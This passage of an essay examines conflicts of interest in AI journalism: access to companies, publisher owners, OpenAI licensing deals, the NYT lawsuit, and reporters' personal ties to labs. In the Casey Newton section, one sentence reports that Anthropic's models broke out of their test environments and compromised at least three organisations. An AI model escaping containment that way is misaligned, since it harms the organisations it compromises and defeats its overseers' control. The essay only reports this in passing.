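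The value of $1,000 per subscriber is plausible, since someone paying The Information's basic price of $399 a year spends that much in about two and a half years. But 500 subscribers is a generous estimate for one story, and the calculation should include only people who would not have subscribed anyway.

The example also assumes that access is worth the same to both outlets, which favours the subscription outlet. A freeze-out would probably cost a specialist site more than a general one. If access were worth $1.2 million to the subscription outlet, the expected cost of publishing would be $600,000, and the outlet would lose money by running the story. Subscriptions therefore encourage tough reporting only when the outlet can keep its readers without access to the company.

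Levy's experience with Facebook suggests another correction. If companies sometimes cut off everyone's access, an outlet should count only the risk that the story adds. Suppose the advertising outlet already had a 20% chance of losing access, and the story raises it to 50%. The increase is 30 percentage points, so the expected cost is $30,000 and the outlet's net loss falls to $10,000.

Editors can also soften a story instead of killing it or publishing it as written. Suppose a gentler version would attract 1.5 million views, worth $15,000, and carry only a 10% extra risk of a freeze-out. Its expected cost would be $10,000, so the ad-funded outlet would expect to make $5,000. An editor who considered only money would therefore soften the story. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect, because they would see a critical article and could not know what an earlier draft had said.

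### What the calculation leaves out

Few editors decide this way, and some of what they care about, such as their outlet's reputation, has no obvious price. Publishing a difficult story can earn trust that lasts for years, and readers who learn that an outlet held back a true story may stop trusting its other work. Jessica Lessin made a similar argument about The Information's readers.

Tough stories also attract sources. Jesse Eisinger, an editor at ProPublica, told CJR for *Access Isn't Everything* (2026) that whistleblowers often come to his newsroom, but that this makes senior officials harder to reach. The officials assume that replying cannot help them or that ProPublica has already made up its mind. He said they often do respond when reporters present facts they cannot deny. ProPublica has thus given up some access to senior officials and gained sources with documents. That is probably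 a good exchange for an investigative newsroom, but it would suit a site that publishes daily interviews with executives much less.

Official access is of almost no use in some investigations. Before the Boston Globe published its 2002 investigation of sexual abuse by priests, its reporters tried to question the city's cardinal, who refused to meet them or look at faxed questions. They published anyway, using court records and interviews with people who described the abuse. Michael Rezendes, one of the reporters, has said that investigative journalism "has almost nothing to do with access journalism".

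The company may also need the outlet. Steve Dowling, the first person OpenAI hired to run communications, wrote in *Axios Communicators* that companies "need the press more than they need us", because a story gains credibility when it has passed through an independent newsroom (Dowling, 2026). He thought company podcasts were useful for recruiting but no substitute for real questions. If he is right, a company that freezes out an important outlet damages itself, and editors can expect a freeze-out to be short or avoidable. OpenAI's long refusal to deal with Karen Hao is evidence that companies do not always agree.

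Dowling is trying to persuade companies to change, which suggests that many of them disagree. In a survey of voters reported by Axios, fewer than 30% of respondents wanted to hear from business leaders through mainstream media, which gives those companies some support. But respondents earning more than $125,000 a year were much more likely to trust traditional news sites. Frontier labs sell to companies and depend on large investors, so they may need those readers more than the overall figure implies.

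Even advocates of bypassing the press sometimes give news outlets a story first. Lulu Cheng Meservey coined the term "go direct" for executives who speak to the public themselves, and founded a communications firm based on the idea. Axios reported that she shared news of the firm's launch with the outlet before announcing it on social media.

### Research on retaliation

The 50% chance in the example was invented, and nobody has published a real figure for AI companies. Researchers have studied how other companies treat the financial press, though. In the best-known survey, *Meet the press* (Journal of Accounting and Economics, 2022), Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists and interviewed 18. The journalists considered it one of their most important jobs to hold companies accountable, but they often faced negative consequences when an article portrayed a company unfavourably.

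LeCompte's *How Financial Journalists Work* gives figures from the 2018 version of the paper. The researchers emailed 14 questions to 4,590 journalists that spring, and about one in ten replied. Asked what would follow a negative article about a company, 53% said they were very likely to hear from its media relations officer, and 22% said they were very likely to lose access to its management.

The 22% is a share of journalists, so it cannot replace the 50% in the calculation. It could reflect frequent retaliation by a few companies or occasional retaliation by many. The sample may also be unrepresentative. LeCompte suggested that especially scrupulous journalists might have been more willing to answer, and they probably write more stories that annoy companies.

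The same survey shows why losing access would hurt journalists. Of those surveyed, 63% were very likely to use private contacts with management when working on a story about a company, compared with 49% for the company's annual or quarterly reports to regulators. An interview supplied by the company also counts as exclusive content, which 79% said was very important to how their employers judged them. Only 43% said the same of the number of readers.

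Companies can also influence reporters without threatening anyone. The economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales argued in 2003 that reporters who rely on a company's managers for information have an incentive to cover it favourably in return. Neither side has to propose a deal, because the reporter can simply notice that managers keep calling after friendly articles.

Xu (2024), in *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks*, tested this idea on newspaper articles about mergers from 1997 to 2016. An alternative explanation was that reporters with good contacts might simply know more and write more accurate articles. To separate the two, Xu compared how The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times covered the same deals. The main comparison used 1,302 articles on 651 deals, one from each paper per deal. Differences in deal quality therefore could not explain why one paper's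 coverage of a buyer was more favorable than the other's.

Xu counted a reporter as having a working relationship with the buyer if they had written about it at least twice in the previous year. Articles by these reporters contained about 37% fewer negative words. On average, about 1.4% of the words in the articles were negative, so a 700-word article by one of these reporters would have roughly six negative words instead of ten. Xu estimated that this effect was comparable to that of a company spending $200,000 a month on advertising in a national newspaper.

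Buyers covered by connected reporters had higher stock returns on the day the article appeared, but the advantage was gone after about 40 trading days. If the reporters had been better informed and had found that a merger was unusually good, the price should have stayed up. Xu also looked at deals that someone else had to cover because a connected reporter had recently left for a better job. The estimated effect was smaller in these cases, but connections were still associated with fewer negative words.

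This is fairly strong evidence of softer coverage, but it is less clear that fear of losing access caused it. Reporters who know managers well may come to share their opinions, or may hope for a job. The connected reporters were 17% more likely than others to be hired later by companies in the industry where they had connections.

Xu's measure would also work badly for a beat reporter at a specialist outlet. Anyone assigned to OpenAI writes about it far more than twice a year, so the measure would count them as connected whether their information comes from Altman's office or from employees who want him gone. A merger is a public event that both newspapers had to describe, so counting negative words in those articles cannot show whether a reporter abandoned an exclusive story.

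*Avoiding Bad Press* (Westphal and Deephouse, 2011) used a large survey of relations between chief executives and journalists. It found that executives tried to ingratiate themselves with journalists after reporting poor earnings, which tended to produce more positive articles. Executives also limited or cut off contact with journalists who wrote negative articles, and other journalists then became less likely to criticise the company.

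A company can benefit from freezing out a reporter even if that reporter is undeterred. Hao kept reporting on OpenAI and wrote a successful book, but another reporter might have heard about her treatment and dropped a question. If a freeze-out becomes public, though, it can make readers suspicious of reporters who still get interviews.

Neither Call and colleagues nor Dyck and Zingales studied AI labs, and their findings may not carry over. Dyck and Zingales wrote before any of today's frontier labs existed. The journalists in the 2018 survey could also use listed companies' audited accounts, which reporters covering OpenAI and Anthropic long lacked. Information from managers was therefore scarcer and probably more valuable, which would make losing access to them more harmful to reporters. But many current and former lab employees were worried enough about the technology to talk to reporters,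 and a company cannot cut off that access by cancelling an interview.

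## Owners, licensing deals and advertisers

Even a reporter who doesn't need interviews at OpenAI may work for a publisher with financial ties to the technology industry. Technology companies, or people who made their fortunes in them, own some of the outlets that cover AI. The companies also buy advertising from publishers and pay to use their articles. Reporters may know little about the terms of these deals.

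### Five owners and their AI interests

Marc Benioff and his wife, Lynne, bought TIME for $190 million in 2018. CNBC reported early talks with a buyer in November 2024, and a month later Benioff said there was "no deal on the table", according to Fortune. Benioff also runs the software company Salesforce, which owns shares in Anthropic and is one of its customers. Outlook Business quoted him calling Anthropic "a rocket ship that will not stop" and reported that Salesforce expected to spend about $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026. That would equal about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue as of April 2026.

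TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was dropping its central safety pledge. An owner trying to protect Salesforce's investment in Anthropic would have been unlikely to choose that headline. But Anthropic had helped TIME with the story, so the story is weak evidence of whether the magazine would publish something Anthropic was trying to hide.

Jeff Bezos has owned The Washington Post since 2013. He founded Amazon and is its executive chair. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also builds its own AI models. In October 2024, Bezos stopped the Post from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. In February 2025, he told its opinion section to write in support of personal liberties and free markets, and the opinion editor, David Shipley, left.

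Those decisions concerned opinion articles, but the Post's news reporters have investigated Amazon. In June 2021 they used federal data to show that Amazon's warehouse workers suffered serious injuries at higher rates than those at other companies. The Post also licensed its articles to OpenAI in April 2025, so Bezos evidently did not stop it from doing business with a competitor of Amazon and Anthropic.

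Patrick Soon-Shiong, a medical entrepreneur who bought the Los Angeles Times in 2018, also blocked an endorsement of Harris. His enthusiasm for AI has affected what the paper publishes. In March 2025 it began adding AI-generated political labels and counterarguments to opinion articles, using technology partly from Perplexity, an AI search company. Within days it removed the AI-generated material from a column about the Ku Klux Klan because the counterargument seemed to play down the group's racism. The paper has a commercial deal with Perplexity but is also one of the publishers suing Cohere, a Canadian AI company, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026).

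Laurene Powell Jobs owns The Atlantic through her company, Emerson Collective. Emerson backed io, a hardware start-up that OpenAI agreed to buy with its own shares in 2025, so it has probably acquired a stake in OpenAI. The Atlantic has nonetheless published damaging reporting on how AI companies obtained their training data. In March 2025, for example, Alex Reisner investigated Meta's use of LibGen, a library of pirated books, and reported that OpenAI had also used it in the past.

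Fortune's owner has the least obvious interest in a frontier lab. Chatchaval Jiaravanon bought the magazine for $150 million as a personal investment (Nusca, 2018, *FORTUNE Sells to Thai Businessman for $150 Million*). His family runs Charoen Pokphand Group, Thailand's biggest conglomerate, and PPC Land lists him as a board member of its telecoms company, True Corporation. True might buy a lab's products, but that would give him little reason to object to Fortune's story revealing Anthropic's unpublished files.

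### Research on owners' interests

Owners can influence coverage without giving orders. An editor at TIME knows that its owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, and could avoid a story without hearing from him. Two studies have looked for this kind of influence in published articles and reached different results.

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened the limits on how many television stations one company could own. In *Corporate Ownership and News Bias* (2000), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman compared coverage of the change in newspapers whose owners had television stations and stood to gain with coverage in newspapers whose owners did not. They found that newspapers whose owners stood to gain reported less about the change's possible harms.

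Stefano DellaVigna and Johannes Hermle found no bias in media outlets' reviews of films from studios with the same owner in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (2017). They examined reviews in outlets owned by News Corp, which then owned 20th Century Fox, and in TIME and other outlets owned by Time Warner, which owned Warner Bros. Because critics might simply like the kind of film their sister studio makes, DellaVigna and Hermle compared reviews of its films with reviews of similar films from other studios, and with reviews in unconnected outlets. They could rule out a bias as small as one extra star, out of four, in every 13 films. They also checked whether outlets skipped their sister studio's bad films, and found no systematic evidence of it.

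DellaVigna and Hermle thought that the critics stayed honest to protect their reputations. Anyone can watch a film and compare a review with dozens of others, so a critic who praised bad films would soon look foolish. Few readers, though, followed the rules on television ownership closely enough to notice what their newspaper had left out.

Owners' interests are more likely to affect investigations of AI labs than reviews of their products. When OpenAI releases a model, millions of people can try it, so an outlet that praised a poor one would embarrass itself. But if only one reporter has heard that a lab ignored a safety test, readers have nothing to check the article against and will not notice if it is never published.

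### What OpenAI pays publishers

The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023. Neither side had disclosed the price, Fortune (2023) reported. That December, Axel Springer, the German owner of Business Insider and Politico, signed a broader deal that covered answers in ChatGPT as well as model training, according to Fortune.

The fullest list of later agreements is *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), from the public relations trade site Everything-PR. Only about one in five of the listed deals has a dollar figure, and most of the figures come from news reports that the companies have not confirmed. The table combines this list with the publishers' own announcements and other reports.

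| Publisher | Signed | Reported value | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | July 2023 | Not disclosed | Original two-year term ended in 2025 |
| Axel Springer (Business Insider, Politico) | December 2023 | About $13 million a year | Three-year term due to end in December |
| Financial Times | April 2024 | $5–10 million a year | Multi-year |
| News Corp (The Wall Street Journal) | May 2024 | $250 million or more over five years | Due to run until 2029 |
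| Vox Media (Vox, The Verge) | May 2024 | Not disclosed | Multi-year; Vox changed owner in July |
| The Atlantic | May 2024 | Not disclosed | Multi-year |
| TIME | June 2024 | Not disclosed | TIME still listed OpenAI as a partner in late 2025 |
| Condé Nast (The New Yorker, Wired) | August 2024 | Not disclosed | Multi-year |
| Future (TechRadar, Tom's Guide) | December 2024 | Not disclosed | Renewed in December |
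| Axios | January 2025 | Not disclosed | Three-year term, to 2028 |
| The Washington Post | April 2025 | Not disclosed | Length not disclosed |
| Folha de S.Paulo | May 2026 | Not disclosed | New; ended Folha's lawsuit |
| Groupe Figaro | November 2026 | Not disclosed | New |

Even the reported values are uncertain. The Decoder's *Vox Media and The Atlantic sign licensing agreements with OpenAI* put Axel Springer's deal at tens of millions of dollars a year, well above the $13 million in the table. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year, according to Press Gazette. That would pay for 10 to 50 reporters at $100,000 each, so it could matter much more to a small publisher than to a large one.

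Licensing fees can be small relative to a large publisher's costs. The New York Times licenses articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, about 1% of what its journalism cost in 2025. Its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, put that cost at more than $2 billion in *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*.

A publisher has most reason to worry about offending OpenAI when its contract is about to expire. News Corp can count on payments until 2029, but Axel Springer's original term ends this month. Three publishing executives told Digiday that OpenAI had become less interested in new deals than it was at first. But Future (2026), a publisher of specialist magazines and websites, announced a renewal with OpenAI on December 3. An executive negotiating a renewal could still see an investigation of OpenAI as badly timed, even if nobody at OpenAI mentions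 it.

Publishers that once sold their archives now also want ChatGPT to show their articles to its users. Digiday noted that TIME's deal explicitly covered training, while The Washington Post's announcement mentioned only summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) found the same trend in a log of deals kept by Rob Kelly.

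A licensing deal with OpenAI may bring a publisher more citations on ChatGPT. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, described an analysis by the companies Press Ranger and OtterlyAI of 129.3 million citations on seven AI platforms. News pages from publishers with OpenAI deals averaged 10.2 citations each on ChatGPT, against 6.9 for pages from other publishers. OpenAI may have signed publishers whose articles ChatGPT would have cited anyway. But if the deals cause the difference, a publisher that lost its deal could lose readers as well as income.

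The study measured what ChatGPT cited, not what publishers wrote about OpenAI. To test whether licensing deals affect coverage, researchers could compare each publisher's articles about OpenAI before and after its deal, using unlicensed publishers over the same period as a comparison group. They would need to count investigations separately, because a publisher could keep printing routine criticism while dropping stories that take months of work.

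OpenAI also funds local news. In July 2026 it promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its technology, to the American Journalism Project, which funds non-profit newsrooms. Axios reported this as an exclusive in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). Tom Rubin, who handles OpenAI's dealings with publishers, told Axios that such partnerships "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". OpenAI also funds four of Axios's own local newsrooms, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*.

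Anthropic was late to sign licensing deals. The Associated Press reportedly became its first news partner in November 2026, though neither has confirmed this. Until then, Anthropic was connected to news organisations mainly through investors such as Amazon and Salesforce, so a newsroom could have had an interest in Anthropic's success without receiving any money from it.

### Staff protests and later stories

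Journalists objected to several of the deals. The Atlantic's employees largely learned of the magazine's deal with OpenAI from outside sources, according to NewsGuild of New York's *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI*. The union was "deeply troubled" and said the magazine and OpenAI had both refused to answer questions about the terms. Business Insider's union wrote to management that OpenAI "may be downplaying rather than elevating our works", according to Scire (2024) in *If it's good for the company now, work with them*.

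The Atlantic's staff later wrote to their managers again, complaining that ChatGPT invented links to the magazine and sent readers to copies of its work, Harrison Dupré reported in *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI*. They also objected that OpenAI had demanded New York Times reporters' notes during its court case. These complaints were about jobs, traffic and the treatment of other journalists, and none of the passages Harrison Dupré quoted accused an editor of softening a story about OpenAI.

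Publishers disagreed about the deals as well. Columbia Journalism Review published 34 interviews with people in news and technology, whose opinions of licensing ranged from "a really scary moment for journalism" to "it could be free money". Jessica Lessin of The Information argued in The Atlantic, shortly before the magazine signed its own deal, that publishers should not license their work for "relative pennies". The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, told The Verge in *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024) that AI was coming quickly and the magazine wanted to be part of the transition.

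Publishers with OpenAI licensing deals have continued to run stories that OpenAI would have disliked. Five months after its owner, Axel Springer, signed a deal, Business Insider drew attention to Sam Altman's signature on OpenAI's equity papers. In August 2026, two years after its deal, TIME published Garrison Lovely's article on OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The strongest example is The New Yorker's investigation of Altman, which appeared about 20 months after Condé Nast licensed the magazine's work to OpenAI.

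The New Yorker had far more at stake than a day's bad publicity for a partner. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz did nearly all their work on the investigation after Condé Nast had signed its licensing deal, so the magazine's editors had plenty of time to abandon it. This is good evidence that a licence doesn't prevent a major investigation at a magazine known for them, but weaker evidence about publishers with less money or editors whose readers wouldn't expect such a story.

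### The New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. OpenAI relies on fair use, an American legal rule that allows some copying without permission. The court considers, among other things, whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

*Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (Willison, 2024) quotes Thompson's argument that The Atlantic's licence would help the Times because such deals set a market. If AI companies regularly pay for articles, a publisher that OpenAI refuses to pay can more easily show that unpaid copying costs it money, which could strengthen its case.

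By late 2026 both sides had asked for rulings without a trial. The publishers argued that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them for answers was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI replied that training was transformative and that its expert had found only 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reported. The US government supported OpenAI's position on training.

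Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. It thought that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.

The lawsuit gives the Times a financial interest in OpenAI's defeat, which may be much larger than any licensed publisher's interest in OpenAI's goodwill. The Times and the other news publishers claim damages on 10.8 million works. American law normally allows at least $750 for each infringed work, which would come to $8.1 billion:

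10.8 million × $750 = $8.1 billion

The real sum could be far lower, because the court has already narrowed some claims and OpenAI may win. The case has also cost the Times more than $20 million, according to Sulzberger. But the Times stands to gain if OpenAI loses, and readers of its critical articles about OpenAI should know that. The paper therefore tells readers of its articles about OpenAI that it has sued the company and that OpenAI denies the claims.

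The suit has not made the Times straightforwardly hostile to the industry. In Barakat's sample of the paper's AI articles from the months just after it sued, most of the people quoted worked in commercial technology.

The Times's Amazon licence complicates the disclosure, because the paper could gain from damages paid by one frontier lab while taking money from a large investor in another, Anthropic. Other publishers also license their work to some AI companies while suing others. News Corp licenses to OpenAI and Meta but is suing Perplexity. Its chief executive, Robert Thomson, said in November 2026 that it would try to get AI companies to pay and would sue those that didn't. The Atlantic and Vox Media, both licensed to OpenAI, are suing Cohere.

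A lawsuit can also end in a deal. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in August 2025 and signed a commercial agreement with it nine months later. If the Times settled on similar terms, it would be taking OpenAI's money instead of opposing it, and would have to change its disclosure. The Times has joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licences (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

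### OpenAI buys a talk show

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, for a price the Financial Times put in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, are former start-up founders. Altman had invested in Coogan's company Soylent, according to TheWrap's *The Media Front*.

Futrelle (2026), in *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination*, put TBPN's audience at about 70,000 viewers a show and compared the price OpenAI paid for it with the $250 million Bezos paid for The Washington Post, whose weekday circulation was then around 450,000. If OpenAI paid $200 million, it spent nearly $2,900 per viewer, while Bezos paid about $560 per weekday copy. But TBPN's viewers include many of the executives and investors whose opinions matter most to an AI company, so OpenAI was not paying for a mass audience.

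OpenAI was fairly open about its reasons. Fidji Simo, one of its senior executives, wrote in a memo that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us", and praised the hosts' instincts for communications and marketing. Altman told Axios that the hosts were "not sensationalist". OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and many people outside the industry had a low opinion of AI.

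OpenAI promised not to interfere with the topics or guests of the talk show it bought. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told Semafor in *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026) that the purchase agreement contained "an editorial independence commitment". He argued that the show would be more effective if people recognised it as independent.

That is a sensible reason to keep the promise, but the rest of the arrangement makes the show's independence hard to believe. OpenAI put TBPN under its communications and marketing arm and closed the show's advertising business, which was worth $30 million. The hosts no longer have to please sponsors, but they now depend on OpenAI for their income.

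Some critics thought the show had little independence to lose. Patrick Redford of Defector, a sports and culture site, wrote that it was already so friendly to powerful people in technology that it was "indistinguishable from marketing". The hosts did not claim to be reporters. Coogan said on air that "we were never in the scoop industry", and Hays said they advised companies offering exclusives to take them to newspapers.

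TBPN doesn't do investigations, so OpenAI is unlikely to suppress one there. OpenAI's purchase of the show could still make it less appealing, particularly to guests from competing labs. Futrelle pointed out that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz started a technology magazine, Future, in 2021 and closed it less than a year and a half later.

### Advertisers

Technology companies have funded news outlets through advertising for longer than through licensing. Google Cloud sponsors The Information, and TIME's events have attracted companies that make or sell AI. An advertiser can also leave more easily than a company with a five-year licence, because it can stop buying ads when its current campaign ends, and the editor may never learn why.

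The best test of this pressure comes from the car industry. Graham Beattie and colleagues, in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), studied how American newspapers covered safety recalls. Readers and advertisers have conflicting interests in this coverage, because readers want to know if their car is dangerous and manufacturers want less attention. Recalls are also public record, so the researchers could see which ones a newspaper had ignored.

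They found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised in them more regularly over the previous two years. Newspapers with strong local competition for readers showed less of this bias, probably because their readers could learn about the recall elsewhere. But the bias was stronger where newspapers competed with online platforms for advertising.

Frontier labs differ from carmakers in two ways. Many newsrooms compete to cover OpenAI, so an outlet that ignores a public failure just leaves the story to a competitor. Researchers can also find a complete list of car recalls, but they would struggle to find one of safety failures at AI labs, and without it they can't count the failures a newspaper didn't cover.

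OpenAI now also competes with publishers for advertising. It has begun selling ads in ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users when Digiday reported on the plan. If the car study is a good guide, publishers that lose advertising to ChatGPT will become more reluctant to offend their remaining advertisers, including Google and Microsoft.

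## Personal ties between AI reporters and the companies they cover

Reporters can have personal ties to AI companies even when their publication refuses the companies' money. Casey Newton, who doesn't let companies he covers advertise in Platformer, is engaged to an Anthropic employee. Other journalists are married to investors, used to work for organisations they now write about, or belong to the same movement as many of their sources.

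These ties are common because the field is small and much of it is in and around San Francisco. Newton lives there, according to his website biography, *Casey Newton*. The Information's first office was a single room shared with one of Jessica Lessin's college friends. People also move between the same few organisations. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described leaving Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder of the Tarbell Center, to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. When Tani asked a media ethics expert about Tarbell's fellowships, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

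A reporter whose partner works at an AI lab has a reason to care how the lab does, even without owning any of it. The conflict is simpler when the reporter or their household has invested in the lab, because they gain when it does. A reporter who used to work at a lab may still have friends there and feel loyal to it. A reporter who belongs to a movement may not think of that as a conflict, but it affects which questions seem important to them.

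### Casey Newton and Anthropic

Newton's boyfriend started work as a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025. In the ethics policy on Platformer's website, Newton wrote that his boyfriend had found the job independently and that Anthropic did not know about the relationship when he applied. His boyfriend will not give him confidential information or act as a source, and his work is outside products and policy, Newton's main focus. They live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. Newton added in February 2026 that they were engaged.

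Newton tells readers about the relationship in five ways:

- He emails every new subscriber a link to the disclosure.
- He publishes it on Platformer's ethics page and updates it when circumstances change.
- He links to it from the home page.
- He links to it in every edition.
- He links to it at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, even if the column never mentions Anthropic.

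The last rule is the most useful because a column that damages OpenAI could help Anthropic, and readers need to know about the tie in that case too. Newton sometimes discloses it even when his rule doesn't require him to. He included the notice in his September 2026 farewell to the Hard Fork podcast because, he said, the column "mentions AI".

The promise of separate finances is harder to assess. Labs often pay engineers partly in shares, and Newton didn't say in his February disclosure whether his fiancé had any. Anthropic has since become a public company worth $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). One newsletter column is unlikely to move the share price of a company that size, but their household could still gain or lose money depending on how Anthropic does. Marriage would also make their finances harder to separate, because California normally treats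 what either spouse earns during a marriage as belonging to both, unless the couple agrees otherwise.

Newton also disclosed stock options in Vox Media, where he worked full time from 2013 to 2020. Vox Media licenses its articles to OpenAI. He mentions the options when he writes about Vox or The Verge as institutions, but not every time he links to one of their stories.

Platformer publishes criticism of Anthropic. In his September 2026 column on the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation, Newton quoted Coxon's accusation that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly". He also quoted Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Newton reminded readers that Anthropic's models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations.

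Newton also admitted that Coxon's post had not made much of an impression on him at first, which he thought revealed something about "the bubble I inhabit". He lives with an Anthropic engineer, so he has more reason than most reporters to find such warnings familiar. Still, anyone who had covered Anthropic for years might have reacted the same way, since its staff had given similar warnings before.

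The column is fairly weak evidence of independence, because Coxon's post already had more than a hundred million views when the column appeared, and leaving it out would have looked odd. A damaging story about Anthropic that only Newton had would be better evidence. Platformer's scoops from early 2026 were about companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Grammarly, but they are too few to show that he avoids Anthropic. Which companies he gets scoops about may also depend on his sources, since an unhappy Anthropic employee could reasonably hesitate to call a reporter who lives with a colleague, and might take the story to Fortune or The Information instead.

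### Jessica Lessin, Sam Lessin and Facebook

Jessica Lessin's best-known ties are to Facebook, now Meta, which builds AI models. Mark Zuckerberg was a groomsman at her wedding, according to Digiday. Her husband, Sam Lessin, sold a start-up to Facebook in 2010 and was a vice-president there until 2014. He is now a partner at Slow Ventures, which invests in start-ups.

Jessica Lessin's ties to Facebook became a public issue in late 2016, when she defended the company in an opinion article for The New York Times. Liz Spayd, the paper's public editor, who reviewed its journalism on readers' behalf, criticised the article for playing down those ties. The opinion editor replied that the disclosure could have been more specific but covered the essentials. A representative of The Information told Digiday that Lessin had submitted a longer disclosure than the one the Times printed.

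When asked about her independence, Lessin has pointed to the site's tough stories, including many about Facebook. The Information has continued to publish news that Meta would have preferred to keep quiet. In January 2025 it reported that Meta had set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had built such a good model so cheaply. Stories like this are good evidence that a friendship with Zuckerberg does not protect Meta from embarrassment. They are weaker evidence that Sam Lessin's investments don't affect coverage, because those investments are in many smaller companies.

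He has also written opinion columns for The Information, and his profile there gives his job as "intern", apparently as a joke. The profile discloses the marriage and invites start-ups to seek investment from him. It names several of his early investments, including the payments app Venmo and the software company Airtable, and ends the list with "etc."

That tells readers he has interests in the industry, but they can't use it to check a particular article. The Information's stories about funding rounds could affect a company he has backed or one of its competitors. There is no evidence that he has influenced such a story. In a 2023 post on the site's forum, he argued that founders had a right to know whose money was behind their venture investors. By the same reasoning, readers of an article about a start-up could fairly ask whether the editor's household has money in it.

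### Reporters from the effective altruism movement

Kelsey Piper has been open about her connection to effective altruism, the movement that inspired Vox's Future Perfect. At Stanford she was president of the student effective altruism group and joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, according to EA Forum's *Kelsey Piper*. In her 2019 talk about Future Perfect at an effective altruism conference, Piper said, "I'm an effective altruist", and said the same of Dylan Matthews and Ezra Klein.

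Piper was also delighted that the charity evaluator GiveWell had traced about $250,000 of donations in 2018 to people who mentioned Vox, a result that most reporters would not count as success. She hoped that some readers would join the effective altruism movement, but she thought that the section needed some distance from the movement to hold it to account. This was one reason the section's founders had not named it after effective altruism.

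Piper's most important test came when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the effective altruism movement's biggest donors, and his foundation had given money to Vox's Future Perfect. Piper sent him questions on Twitter, and he replied with insults about regulators and agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. After Vox published the exchange, he complained that he had been talking to "a friend of mine" and had not meant the messages to be public.

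So the tie probably helped Piper get the story, and she published it anyway, which did some damage to the movement's reputation. This doesn't show that she would have spotted problems at FTX while Bankman-Fried was still admired. A shared outlook is more likely to delay a reporter's suspicions than to make them hide a scandal once everyone knows about it.

Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, had a closer professional tie. He used to be head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, and such a job partly involves protecting the organisation's reputation. Before that he was a journalist at The Economist and Protocol, among others. Transformer gives this history on its About page, but its promise to disclose ties to funders would apply to a story about the Centre only if the Centre were a funder. Readers of such a story who missed the About page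 might not learn that the editor used to speak for the Centre.

Hashim's background would most obviously affect coverage of effective altruism, but Transformer mostly writes about companies and politics. In one 2026 sample, its headlines included criticism of OpenAI but none that was clearly critical of Anthropic. That difference should not be attributed to effective altruism alone. Many people in the movement used to regard Anthropic as the responsible lab, but Nolan described an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. A reporter who shares the movement's views may now be harder on Anthropic than one who doesn't.

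Naina Bajekal, a former executive editor of TIME, wrote the magazine's August 2022 cover story on effective altruism. By December 2025 she was director of communications at Coefficient Giving, and she defended its support for Tarbell in a statement to Tani, saying the foundation had "no involvement in coverage decisions".

TIME's coverage of the movement was sometimes critical. In February 2023, six months after the cover story, the magazine published women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in effective altruism. The following month it reported that the movement's leaders had received repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried years before FTX failed. Charlotte Alter wrote both articles, which were much more damaging than a magazine courting the movement would want to print.

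Moves like Bajekal's from TIME and Dylan Matthews's from Vox to the same foundation create a general problem. Journalists who cover a rich foundation or lab know that it might one day hire them, and newsrooms can't require them to disclose a job that nobody has offered. Bajekal's move is not evidence that she softened any coverage at TIME.

### Does disclosure work?

Most of these journalists rely on disclosure, but experiments give some reason to doubt that it is enough. In the best-known one, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, sent them suggestions.

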